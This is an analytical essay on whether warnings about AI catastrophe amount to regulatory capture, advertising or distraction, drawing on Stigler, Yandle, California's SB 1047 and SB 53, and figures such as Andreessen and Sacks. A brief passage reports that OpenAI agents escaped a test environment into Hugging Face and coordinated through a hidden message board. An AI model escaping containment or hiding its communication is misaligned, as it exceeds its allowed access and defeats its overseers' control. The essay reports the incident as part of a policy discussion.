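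Bruce Yandle, another economist, explained how such rules can win public support. He had reviewed proposed federal regulations in the 1970s and was surprised to find companies did not always oppose the expensive ones. Some even feared he might get rid of them. His *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) compared this to the laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists lobbied for these laws because they objected to drinking, and bootleggers supported them because they took over the Sunday trade. Officials were content because the laws were easy to administer.

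Yandle's account works whether or not the Baptists were right about alcohol. Stigler's theory needs more caution. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that the United States deregulated airlines and trucking within a decade of Stigler's article, and that industries fought the environmental and consumer rules of the same period. They also note that the truck limits have an innocent explanation. States with long railroad hauls may have had fewer people, which would make heavy trucks more useful and less dangerous there. Most importantly for the AI dispute, they criticize Stigler for assuming, without evidence, that a rule that helps an industry must hurt the public.

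### The accusation reaches AI

In *Why AI Will Save the World*, published in June, Marc Andreessen (2023) applied Yandle's comparison to AI, using national Prohibition as the example instead of Sunday closing laws. He granted that the Baptists of AI were sincere: "strap them to a polygraph, they really mean it." The bootleggers were chief executives who would make more money if regulation protected a cartel of approved AI companies from start-ups and from open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. Andreessen thought the bootleggers usually win. His proof was the Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking reform of 2010, after which the largest banks grew larger.

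In a September 2023 talk on regulatory capture, the venture capitalist Bill Gurley said Silicon Valley had succeeded because it was so far from Washington, 2,851 miles away. In October Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, told the Australian Financial Review that some large technology companies were spreading fear of extinction to avoid competing with open source. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic of trying to capture the regulation of their industry.

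Put together, their argument runs roughly like this:

1. AI safety rules impose fixed costs, which are about the same for a company of any size.
2. Fixed costs weigh most heavily on small companies.
3. Large companies know this, and want the rules.
4. Therefore listeners should discount large companies' warnings about AI.

People who make this argument often conflate three claims: that a rule would favor established companies, that the warning behind the rule is false, and that the person who gives the warning is lying. Any one of these can be true without the others. A ban on lead paint might ruin small paint makers even though lead is poisonous, and a large paint maker that lobbied for the ban might believe everything it said about lead.

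### Who pays for a safety rule

Good evidence from other industries supports the claim about fixed costs. Sam Peltzman, who further developed Stigler's theory, observed that even rules that improve health or safety can reduce competition, according to the economics blog Conversable Economist (2022). Large drug companies can afford the Food and Drug Administration's required trials much more easily than small ones can, and the costs of Dodd-Frank led many smaller banks to close or sell.

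Suppose a safety law costs every AI developer $2 million a year for testing, paperwork and lawyers. A company with $500 million in revenue pays 0.4 percent of its revenue. A start-up with $5 million pays 40 percent, which would probably ruin it. If the law exempts every company with less than $500 million in revenue, the start-up pays nothing while the large company still pays, so the law slightly favors the start-up. A company just below the threshold has only a weak reason to stay there, because crossing it costs only $2 million a year.

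Whether a safety rule protects large companies therefore depends on details that the general argument leaves out. Stigler's evidence suggests that legislators often look after small firms. When the government gave refiners quotas to import cheap foreign oil, the smallest refiners received 11.4 percent of their daily needs and the largest 3.8 percent. Stigler thought this was typical, because small firms have more political influence than their market share would give them.

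A size threshold is a weaker answer to the charge of capture when the rule is a licensing requirement, as Altman had proposed. If only the most capable models need a license, a start-up can ignore the requirement until it becomes a serious competitor to the established companies, but an official can then delay or refuse its license. The official may also depend on those companies for advice. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that capture is more likely where technology changes quickly, a few firms hold most of the resources, and regulators know less than the firms they regulate. AI meets all three conditions, so critics of Altman's proposal had a serious objection, whatever his reasons for making it.

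### Whether large companies want the rules

The claim that large companies want safety rules has much less support. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues against a central AI regulator, partly because of the risk of regulatory capture. Yet it concedes that in recent decades the technology industry has rarely lobbied for rules to keep out competitors.

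*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) draws on 17 anonymous interviews with AI policy experts, held in January and February 2024. The experts included current and former congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks and advocacy groups. None worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. The researchers asked them what these companies wanted from policy and how they tried to get it.

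Most of the experts feared that capture would produce weak rules or none at all. They mentioned efforts to widen the exemption for open-source models in the European Union's AI Act, to raise its thresholds so that it covered fewer models, and to leave the industry to regulate itself. One said that trade associations generally lobbied against any rules for general-purpose AI. Wei and colleagues also noted that many companies that publicly supported regulation were much less supportive in private.

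The possibility that companies were using AI policy to affect competition came up in only three interviews, and in two of those the expert played it down. One said that AI developers weren't yet seeking such protection because they hadn't turned their products into successful businesses, which is no longer true. The other said that regulatory barriers hardly mattered when a single training run could cost a billion dollars. That cost already keeps most newcomers out.

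A former congressional staffer described a subtler motive. A large company may want the law to require what it already does, so that its competitors have to pay to catch up and it pays nothing new. This is a form of bootlegging, but most of the cost falls on other large companies that have been less careful.

Seventeen interviews can't establish how common this is, and the experts were describing companies from the outside. But the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight* describes similar evidence from news articles, in which researchers found 27 known patterns of corporate capture in the AI industry. They compared the methods to those of tobacco, drug and oil companies, which are known more for resisting regulation than requesting it.

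The experts mentioned agenda-setting more often than any other form of influence, in 15 of the 17 interviews. Companies told officials, for example, that regulation would make the United States lose an AI race with China. One expert also described something closer to stigma, in which executives who opposed regulation dismissed outside experts as "old" and out of date, and said that people who really build AI aren't afraid of it.

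Wei and colleagues doubted the sincerity of some accusations of capture, particularly those that served the accusing company's interests, and cited Andreessen and LeCun among their examples. Andreessen's firm, a16z, invests in AI start-ups, and LeCun's employer was giving its Llama models away while its competitors sold theirs. Andreessen's firm later extended the charge to advocacy groups and said this was why it had built its own political program.

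### What a conflict of interest shows

A warning from a company that would profit from being believed is weaker evidence than one from a disinterested person, but it isn't evidence that the danger is unreal. Suppose a senator thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the next generation of AI will be very dangerous. If the company would warn her whether or not the danger was real, she learns nothing from the warning and should stay at 10 percent. If it would warn her 90 percent of the time when the danger was real and 60 percent of the time when it wasn't, she should move up to about 14 percent. She should become less worried only if companies warn more often when there is nothing to fear, and capture theory gives no reason to expect that.

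Andreessen accepted part of this point. He wrote that it was not enough to "identify the actors and impugn their motives," and argued that AI has no desires and so will not decide to kill anyone. He then treated that argument as settled in his policy proposals. According to The Decoder's *Will AI save the world?*, Andreessen wanted governments to let big companies build AI as fast as they could, but not to let them form a protected cartel based on "incorrect claims of AI risk." Calling the claims "incorrect" relies entirely on his argument about AI, and a cartel would be objectionable even if the claims were true.

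He also questioned motives again, writing that AI safety researchers "are paid to be doomers." But cancer researchers are paid to study cancer, and few people take their salaries as a reason to doubt that cancer is deadly. In notes on Andreessen's essay, the literary scholar Alan Jacobs followed a link that was supposed to show universities paying people to attack AI, and found that it led to Stanford researchers who had studied both the benefits and the dangers of the technology.

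A critic who accuses someone of lying needs evidence that the person privately believes something else. The public record mostly suggests that those accused were sincere. Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival in February 2015, months before he helped found OpenAI, when he had no position in the industry to protect. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies modern AI, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the danger. When Ng made his accusation, Hinton replied that his own departure did not fit it.

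Andreessen's best evidence that the warnings were insincere was that some of the people giving them were building the technology themselves. "Watch their actions, not their words," he advised, and in 2026 the investor and White House adviser David Sacks challenged the labs to stop by themselves. A company that continues may not believe its own warning, or it may believe that competitors would carry on without it and take less care, so that stopping would badly hurt the company and protect nobody. That reasoning is convenient for the company, but its leaders could still believe it. A company's response to a law that also bound all of its competitors would be better evidence, because a company that believed its warnings would then have less reason to object.

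### California's SB 1047

California state senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The final bill covered only AI models whose training used more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million, and modified versions of those models if the modification cost more than $10 million and used enough computing. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, hire outside auditors, and report safety incidents within 72 hours. The state attorney general could have sued a company whose failure to take reasonable care led to mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage.

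The $100 million threshold largely resolved the objection about fixed costs. If compliance cost $2 million a year, as in the example above, that would be at most 2 percent of the cost of training one covered model. A start-up with $5 million in revenue would have no compliance costs unless it had raised enough from investors to spend $100 million training a model.

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed this bill. If large AI companies had wanted safety rules to protect them from start-ups, they should have supported it or asked for a lower threshold. Anthropic withheld its support in July and asked for changes, including weaker enforcement before any harm had occurred. After the legislature made many of those changes in August, Anthropic wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The bill's firmer supporters included Hinton, Yoshua Bengio (another pioneer of neural networks),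 the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, and more than a hundred current and former employees of AI companies. Elon Musk also backed it, although it would have applied to his own company.

Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator, Ng and LeCun opposed the bill, as did the Stanford AI researcher Fei-Fei Li and several Democratic members of Congress, including Nancy Pelosi. People who had accused large companies of wanting safety rules now opposed the bill alongside most of those companies.

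This is strong evidence that large companies did not want this particular rule, but weaker evidence about their views on rules in general. OpenAI argued that the federal government should handle the issue, and a company could oppose liability in California while hoping for a federal license that suited it better.

One safety advocate who backed the bill did have a plausible financial interest in it. The Center for AI Safety's political arm sponsored the bill, and the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, had co-founded Gray Swan, a company that sold AI safety tools. Critics pointed out that a law requiring safety work might bring the company customers. Hendrycks gave up his stake in July and challenged the investors who opposed the bill to do the same.

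Both sides misled people about what the bill would do. Opponents said that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate how others might misuse their software. Early versions did require some statements to the state under penalty of perjury, but perjury requires knowingly lying under oath, so an honest failure to foresee misuse would not have counted. The legislature removed the provision in August. After another amendment limited the bill's shutdown requirement to copies under the developer's control, some critics kept warning that developers of open-source models would need a way to shut down copies on other people's computers.

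The bill would have added audits and lawsuits to what had been voluntary promises, though supporters often said it only asked companies to do what they had already promised. They were also wrong to say that the first version would affect only giant companies. It covered any model that could match the performance of one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024, and since the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls every year, it would eventually have covered much smaller developers. Even under the final text, start-ups that relied on Meta's free models could have suffered if Meta had become more reluctant to release them. Opponents who raised these points were making a fair argument about how the bill would work, which did not depend on anybody's sincerity.

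Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. His stated reason was the threshold that protected start-ups. He wrote that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security," because smaller models might turn out to be just as dangerous. Legislators who exempt small companies to avoid the charge of capture invite this objection.

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, became law exactly a year later. It kept the threshold of 10^26 operations and put its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and can be fined up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold. Smaller developers that train equally large models have lighter duties, so a start-up that has raised billions of dollars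 but has few sales can avoid the strictest requirements. This is good for competition but may be bad for safety.

Weeks after Anthropic endorsed SB 53, Sacks accused the company of using fear to capture regulators. The accusation is hard to defend as a claim about start-ups, because the law spares them its main burdens. The congressional staffer's version fits better, since Anthropic already published a plan of the kind the law requires and some of its large competitors had done less. But to call that capture in the sense Wei and colleagues use, Sacks would also need to show that the public is worse off when every large developer has to publish its plan.

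### The same suspicion on the left

Left-wing critics of the industry share Andreessen's suspicion of company leaders who warn about extinction, although most of these critics want more regulation. Some think the warnings are advertising, because saying a product could destroy the world makes it sound very powerful. Others think the warnings distract people from harm that AI is already doing, and many critics hold both views.

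Emily Bender, a linguist, and Alex Hanna, a sociologist, developed this view in their book *The AI Con*. They call doomers and boosters "two sides of the same coin" because both believe that enormously powerful AI is inevitable. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, and his warning that AI could cause human extinction received wide attention. Bender, Hanna and Muldowney (2026) responded with a reading list for anxious friends, *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism*. They regretted that politicians were falling for "the narrative of Big Tech" and described their podcast as applying "ridicule as praxis" to ideas like artificial general intelligence.

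The most detailed version of the advertising charge appeared the day before, in Richard Seymour's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (Jacobin, 2026). Seymour borrows the historian Lee Vinsel's word "criti-hype" for criticism that feeds on hype and adds to it. He doesn't doubt the sincerity of Coxon or of Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who put the chance of extinction within ten years above 10 percent. He objects that the warnings suggest the work is supremely important and give responsible people a reason to carry on with it before someone worse does. Serazio's *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* (Fortune, 2026) also argues that a warning can double as a pitch.

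This is more careful than calling people liars, but a warning can be both good advertising and true, so the charge can't replace an argument about the danger itself. Seymour supplies one, and it closely resembles Andreessen's. Andreessen had written that AI would not come alive any more than a toaster would. Seymour writes that a language model has no more internal goals than a thermostat, and that researchers who speak of its "goals" are only describing regularities in its output. But a thermostat heats a house without having goals, and a system that reliably acts as though it wants to avoid being switched off may cause the same trouble whether or not it wants anything. Seymour grants that talking about goals predicts these systems' behavior well in the situations researchers have tested, which is nearly all that people worried about AI need for their argument.

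It is also unclear how well the warnings work as advertising. Jacobin observes that they haven't hurt business, but that doesn't show that they help. Showing that would require comparing how investors or customers respond to a company that talks about extinction and to a similar company that doesn't. Andreessen offered an explanation that doesn't depend on attracting customers. He quoted the mathematician John von Neumann's remark about Oppenheimer, that some people "confess guilt to claim credit for the sin." Such vanity may explain some warnings from people who build AI, but it can't explain warnings from people who never worked on it.

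### Testing the distraction charge

The charge of distraction is easier to test, because it predicts that people who hear about extinction will care less about other harms. Critics have made it since at least 2023, when a Nature editorial, discussed in *Big bang, low bar*, told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today." Lennard's *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (2026), in The Intercept, made the same charge, arguing that a choice between apocalypse and redemption leaves out data centers and military AI while executives grow rich. Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn't Hypothetical. It's Already Here* (2026) pointed to the use of unreliable AI in health care and war.

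Some of the resentment behind the charge comes from experience. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) reports that people who studied bias and other present harms struggled for years to get attention and funding. Companies penalized some of them for raising these issues, then invested in the concerns of people worried about extinction. Timnit Gebru, for example, lost her job at Google in 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the harms of large language models. In terms of the four-question test, these researchers had suffered professionally for their views while their rivals were gaining money and influence.

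Their complaint assumes that the public has a fixed amount of attention to give AI, so that more for extinction means less for bias. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, explains that alarm about extinction may also increase attention to AI as a whole, and that bias may gain more from this increase than it loses in the competition. Häggström, who sympathizes more with the safety side, cites an early study of the aftermath of two widely reported open letters about AI risk in spring 2023. Attention to present harms and resources for addressing them appear to have risen substantially during the rest of that year, although many other things could have caused the rise.

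Experiments can separate these causes. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three in 2024 with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. They randomly assigned people to read five headlines with short introductions about AI's threat to humanity's existence, its immediate harms, or its benefits. A control group read none. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes and, in the later studies, how likely those outcomes were and how much they would matter.

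The headlines about extinction raised ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. In the first study they raised ratings of AI's ability to cause those harms by 0.18 points, though the evidence for this effect was much weaker when the researchers repeated the test. In every group of the third study, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

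One result did suggest distraction. In the second study, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that just missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. The larger third study repeated the measurement and found a small difference in the opposite direction, which could easily have been due to chance.

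These experiments are good evidence against the simplest form of the charge, that readers who worry about extinction forget about bias. They are weaker evidence against other forms. Participants read a few headlines once and answered questions soon afterwards, whereas the critics have in mind years of news coverage. The participants also were not legislators, editors or heads of foundations, who have to divide limited time and money. Hoes qualified her own conclusion, telling the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

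The experts in the study by Wei and colleagues thought that companies steer officials toward some problems and away from others. One of them said that heavy attention to generative AI, rather than to extinction, had let the use of AI by police and armies go unexamined. California's record in 2024 doesn't suggest that talk of extinction crowded out other laws either. In the month before he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom signed more than a dozen other AI bills, including several on deepfakes.

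The left no longer agrees about this. Eight days before it published Seymour, Jacobin ran Garrison Lovely's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), which treats existential risk as real and as a reason to take on the industry's power. In The Nation, Futrelle's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (2026) urged readers to be afraid and called for aggressive regulation. "Denier," borrowed from the argument over climate change, stigmatizes the other side in turn. It is no more precise than "doomer," since it can cover both an investor who opposes all regulation and a linguist who wants a lot of it.

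### What survives of each charge

The capture charge is still a good reason to read a proposed rule closely, especially one that requires a license or turns a company's existing practices into law. A critic can make that case without mentioning anyone's motives. The charge is a poor general explanation of why AI companies warn about catastrophe, because the largest companies mostly fought the rules that were supposed to protect them. Their lobbying deserves at least as much suspicion when it weakens a rule as when it supports one.

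The advertising charge is still a reason to give less weight to what a company says about its own product. It doesn't apply to people with nothing to sell, and it hardly applies to someone who resigns and tells the public that the product is dangerous. Headlines about extinction don't seem to make ordinary readers care less about present harms, but it is still unclear whether such warnings lead foundations and legislatures to spend less money and time on those harms.

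None of this supports the claim that the people giving warnings are lying, which is the part of the accusation most likely to damage their reputations. A legislator who believes that safety advocates are a front for large companies can dismiss their arguments without calling them doomers.

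## US officials and investors take up the labels, 2025 to August 2026

The charge of regulatory capture reached the top of the US government in February 2025, when Vice President JD Vance spoke at an international AI summit in Paris. The first summit in the series, in Britain in 2023, had been about AI safety. Vance said he had come to talk about opportunity instead, and that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety." He said countries would win it by building power plants and chip factories.

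According to Roll Call's transcript, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), Vance also said that demands for the most aggressive regulation very often came from companies that already led the market. When a "massive incumbent" asked for safety rules, he said, governments should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the incumbent. That is a fair question about any rule, but his premise was doubtful, because OpenAI, Google and Meta had all opposed California's SB 1047 only months before.

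Vance's term "hand-wringing" evokes the same stereotype as "decel," someone who frets while other people build, and a vice president has the power to make other officials adopt it. He did not use the word "doomer" or accuse anyone of lying, though, and many of his complaints were about other issues, such as European rules on online content, the cost of privacy law for small firms, and political bias in image generators. Near the end he added that safety concerns did not all "go out the window, but focus matters."

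### Two institutes drop the word "safety"

Three days after the speech, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced models for the government, the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the new name reflected a focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech." Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said its work "won't change," and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start.

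The timing suggests that Britain wanted to please Washington, though it may have anticipated the new administration's tastes before Vance expressed them. The government announced a new team on criminal misuse and an agreement with Anthropic on the same day, and it probably needed more than three days to arrange them.

Britain was still worried about AI escaping human control after the change. Ten days later, a minister told Parliament that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from misuse, and that the country must not ignore this (Parallel Parliament, 2025). People worried about biased decisions had more reason to feel excluded than people worried about extinction.

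On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In the department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards." The old institute had no power to limit companies, which let it test their models voluntarily.

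Most of the new center's tasks were familiar. It would make voluntary agreements with developers, evaluate whether their models posed risks to national security, study foreign AI systems, and defend American companies against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad. The more important change may have been an instruction to concentrate on "demonstrable risks," such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Nobody can demonstrate what a superintelligence would do before one exists, the way an evaluator can demonstrate that a model helps someone break into a computer. An agency that follows the instruction strictly will therefore tend to neglect the danger that "doomers" worry about most.

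Observers disagreed about how much had changed. MacKenzie, writing for an advocacy group in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, said the institute's core mission would continue under a new name. Carvao (2025), at Harvard, saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability toward innovation, speed and competition. The list of tasks partly supports both views. Advocates also had a reason to stress continuity, because the agency was more likely to survive if it seemed useful to the new administration.

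The renaming shows that by mid-2025 "safety" had become an awkward word in an American agency's title. This resembles the hiding that stigma can cause, though the agencies mostly hid the word itself and could keep testing models for dangerous abilities as long as they called the work security.

### Sacks declares the doomers wrong

David Sacks, the White House adviser, used the insult itself. "The Doomer narratives were wrong," he wrote on X in August 2025. Lichtenberg (2025), in *Trump’s AI czar plants flag in ‘doomer’ debate*, summarized his four reasons:

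1. Doomers had expected one AI to improve itself rapidly and leave every competitor behind. Instead, five large American companies kept overtaking one another with models of similar ability.
2. Open-source models offered 80 to 90 percent of the capability at 10 to 20 percent of the cost, which made a monopoly less likely.
3. Start-ups were building specialized products on top of general models, so no single system would capture all the value.
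4. Models still needed people to give them context, prompt them and check their output. At setting their own objectives they were "still at zero."

The first three are evidence against one forecast, in which a single company or machine suddenly gains control of everything. Some people worried about AI did expect something like that. But many others fear competition itself, because a company that is afraid of being overtaken has less time to test its models. They see five companies leapfrogging one another as the problem. Open-source models do weaken monopolies, but nobody can recall the copies of a model that turns out to be dangerous.

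The fourth reason was better, because a system that needs constant supervision is unlikely to take over anything. But it described the models of 2025, so it could not refute anyone who expected the danger to come from later ones. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They had coordinated through a hidden message board, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. People were plainly not checking each step, though the incident does not show that AI systems choose their own ultimate goals.

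Sacks also widened the group that the label covered by calling "apocalyptic predictions of job loss" as overhyped as AGI. Vance had similarly complained in Paris about AI leaders who talked of replacing workers. But someone can expect mass layoffs without expecting extinction, and the evidence is different for each. Lichtenberg countered Sacks's optimism with a survey that found a 140 percent jump in layoffs in July 2025, with nearly half connected to AI and "technological updates," but that figure isn't evidence about whether a superintelligence would obey people.

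By January 2026 the accusation had a patriotic element. Sacks warned that pessimism could make America lose the AI race, and Fortune (2026) reported that he equated calls for better safety infrastructure with willfully abandoning the race. Officials had earlier directed a similar suspicion at Oppenheimer and SANE, though Sacks accused his opponents of helping China by mistake, not of working for it.

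### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

Roytburg (2025), in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*, reported that in November 2025 Sacks blamed Americans' distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex," a phrase modeled on President Eisenhower's "military-industrial complex." In his account, rich supporters of effective altruism had paid for a campaign to frighten the public about "Godlike" AI. Sacks relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who had mapped hundreds of organizations concerned with existential risk and traced more than $1 billion of their funding to a small group of donors. The donors included Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, and Sam Bankman-Fried, whose giving had ended when his cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022.

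Sacks was claiming that a few donors supply most of the money, that they use it to buy propaganda, and that the propaganda is why the public distrusts AI.

The first is largely true. Funders' public records and estimates suggest that philanthropists gave about $550 million to AI safety in 2025, though that total includes some double counting. About $400 million came from Coefficient Giving, a foundation called Open Philanthropy until that November. Its money comes overwhelmingly from Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Because AI safety gets most of its money from this one foundation, the field has good reason to care what the foundation thinks. Moskovitz and Tallinn were also early investors in Anthropic, so critics can fairly ask whether their donations and investments serve the same end.

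The second claim is much weaker, because a lot of what Sacks called "propaganda money" pays for technical research. Coefficient Giving granted $36 million to Redwood Research, which studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are working against their users. After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI asked Redwood to help investigate. TNW reported that Redwood's chief scientist and two researchers from METR, another evaluator, spent six days on OpenAI's premises. Other grants do go to groups that campaign for strict regulation, and Sacks could reasonably have criticized those.

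A comparison with industry lobbying also depends on what one counts. Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. Safety philanthropy was about four times as large, but that total covers laboratories, training and grants around the world. The lobbying figure leaves out other ways companies seek influence, such as advertising and industry-funded election groups.

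A closer comparison is the number of federal lobbyists on each side. *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026), written for Public Citizen, a consumer group that wants AI regulated, gives a rough version of this count. It counts a lobbyist who worked for three clients as three hirings. Companies and their trade groups accounted for 5,016 hirings on AI issues in 2025, while unions, universities, advocacy groups and all other clients accounted for 1,094. Andreessen Horowitz alone hired 42 lobbyists. These figures exaggerate the opposition to safety rules, because the corporate clients include hospitals and Netflix, and most of the lobbyists also work on other issues. Even so, the non-corporate clients accounted for only 18 percent of hirings, and safety advocates were a minority of that group.

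Companies do not all lobby for the same thing. Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) found that 11 large technology companies and their trade associations spent $41.8 million on federal lobbying, on all subjects, in the first half of 2026. In the second quarter, Meta spent nearly $6 million, Anthropic $1.97 million and OpenAI $1.2 million. Anthropic lobbied on issues including export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards, and spent more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). A critic looking for paid advocacy of safety rules could find some in these public filings, although Anthropic's second-quarter spending was only about a third of Meta's.

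For comparison, Coefficient Giving estimates that philanthropic funding to limit climate change was roughly $9 billion to $15 billion in 2023. The foundation uses the figure to argue that AI safety needs more money, so it isn't neutral, but the difference is too large for its choice of estimate to matter much. Climate campaigners haven't persuaded everyone even with that much funding, so half a billion dollars a year is unlikely to be enough to create a nation's distrust of AI.

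Sacks's argument depended most on the third claim, about public opinion. As evidence, he cited polling in which 83 percent of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, against 39 percent in the United States. Those numbers match an Ipsos survey that Stanford's AI Index published in 2025. In the same survey, the figure was 40 percent in Canada and 36 percent in the Netherlands. An American propaganda campaign might have reached Canadians, but it does not easily explain why the Dutch were even warier. Rich countries differ from China in many other ways, including how fast living standards have recently risen and how freely newspapers can criticize technology.

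The content of people's worries also doesn't fit the idea that a $1 billion campaign about godlike AI produced them. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people's fears about AI concern cheating, bias and job loss, not the subjects the billionaires talk about. Adelstein supports the movement, but his account is consistent with Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, whose participants also thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

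Sacks's story was still politically convenient because, like Reagan's story about the nuclear freeze, it discredited a popular opinion without insulting the voters who held it. It is hard to find anyone who lost a grant or a job because of the phrase. TNW reported that Coefficient Giving expected to give away $2 billion across all its causes in 2026. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, did say that the name "effective altruism" had "a lot of baggage at this point," but Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction probably contributed more to that than Sacks did.

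A better reason to worry about funding is that AI wealth would make safety organizations too gentle with AI companies, whereas Sacks thought they were too alarmist. Berger expects this wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI sell shares to the public, and some of it would pay for independent scrutiny of those same companies. If their share prices fell, the budgets for that scrutiny would fall too, so a researcher whose funding depends on Anthropic's valuation has a reason not to damage it.

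### OpenAI's subpoenas

Like Sacks, OpenAI suspected that hidden funding was behind calls for regulation. In 2025 it sent subpoenas, which are legal demands for documents or testimony, to at least seven nonprofits that had criticized it. NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025) reported that the groups considered the demands far too broad and a form of intimidation. OpenAI issued them as part of its legal fight with Elon Musk, who was suing over its plan to restructure as a more conventional company.

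One target was Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, a small group that had worked on California's SB 53 and opposed the restructuring. In *OpenAI #15*, the blogger thezvi quotes Calvin's account of a sheriff's deputy coming to the door as he and his wife sat down to dinner. Calvin said OpenAI demanded all his private communications about SB 53. He kept quiet until the governor had signed the bill because he did not want to distract from it.

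Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, gave a different explanation, according to The Decoder. He said that Encode had taken Musk's side early in the lawsuit, so OpenAI was entitled to look for conflicts of interest and ties to competitors. He also said that delivery by a sheriff was standard procedure. He denied that OpenAI had opposed SB 53, saying it had only submitted comments about making the bill consistent with other standards.

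Kwon's account explains why OpenAI would ask Encode about money from Musk, but it explains far less well why the company needed Calvin's messages about a state bill that had nothing to do with the restructuring. Some of the targets were also unlikely allies for Musk. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, pointed out that it had said Musk ran his own AI company so badly that OpenAI looked saintly by comparison. OpenAI may have believed that a rival was coordinating its critics. If so, its theory was much like Sacks's, and it could make the people it suspected hand over their records.

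A small organization that receives a subpoena like these has to find a lawyer and search its files, whether or not anybody thinks less of it. Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, said that insurers had refused to cover the group because of news about its subpoena. This is the kind of harm Link and Phelan had in mind, in which institutions avoid a target without meaning it any ill will. The subpoenas also worried people inside OpenAI. Joshua Achiam, who led its work on mission alignment, wrote publicly that they did not seem great, and added that he was possibly risking his whole career by saying so.

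The subpoenas are weaker evidence of a stigma on warnings about superintelligence. The San Francisco Foundation, which received one after leading a petition against OpenAI's restructuring, is a community charity, not an AI safety group. The targets had their criticism of OpenAI in common. The subpoenas also did not silence them for long, since several were describing the experience to national news organizations within weeks.

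### Clark's essay and Sacks's accusation

On October 13, 2025, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, published *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, an essay based on a recent speech. He wrote that he was hopeful about technology and afraid of what his industry was making (Clark, 2025). He recalled seeing threatening shapes in his dark bedroom as a child, then turning on the light and finding piles of clothes (Tom's Guide, *Anthropic co-founder warns that you should be afraid of AI*). He thought that with AI, people who turned on the light would find real creatures.

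One objection to this metaphor is that a language model isn't alive. Clark responded in a note to the essay that his argument did not depend on whether AI systems were conscious. He argued that when a system shows "situational awareness," meaning that it can recognize facts about its own circumstances, something complicated is happening inside it that its makers can't fully explain or predict, and he found that frightening.

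Sacks responded on X the next day. He accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and of being mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups. California's governor had signed SB 53 two weeks earlier, but the accusation was a weak complaint about that law. It was no better as an answer to Clark, because it questioned his motives for raising whether anyone can predict these systems and didn't address the issue itself.

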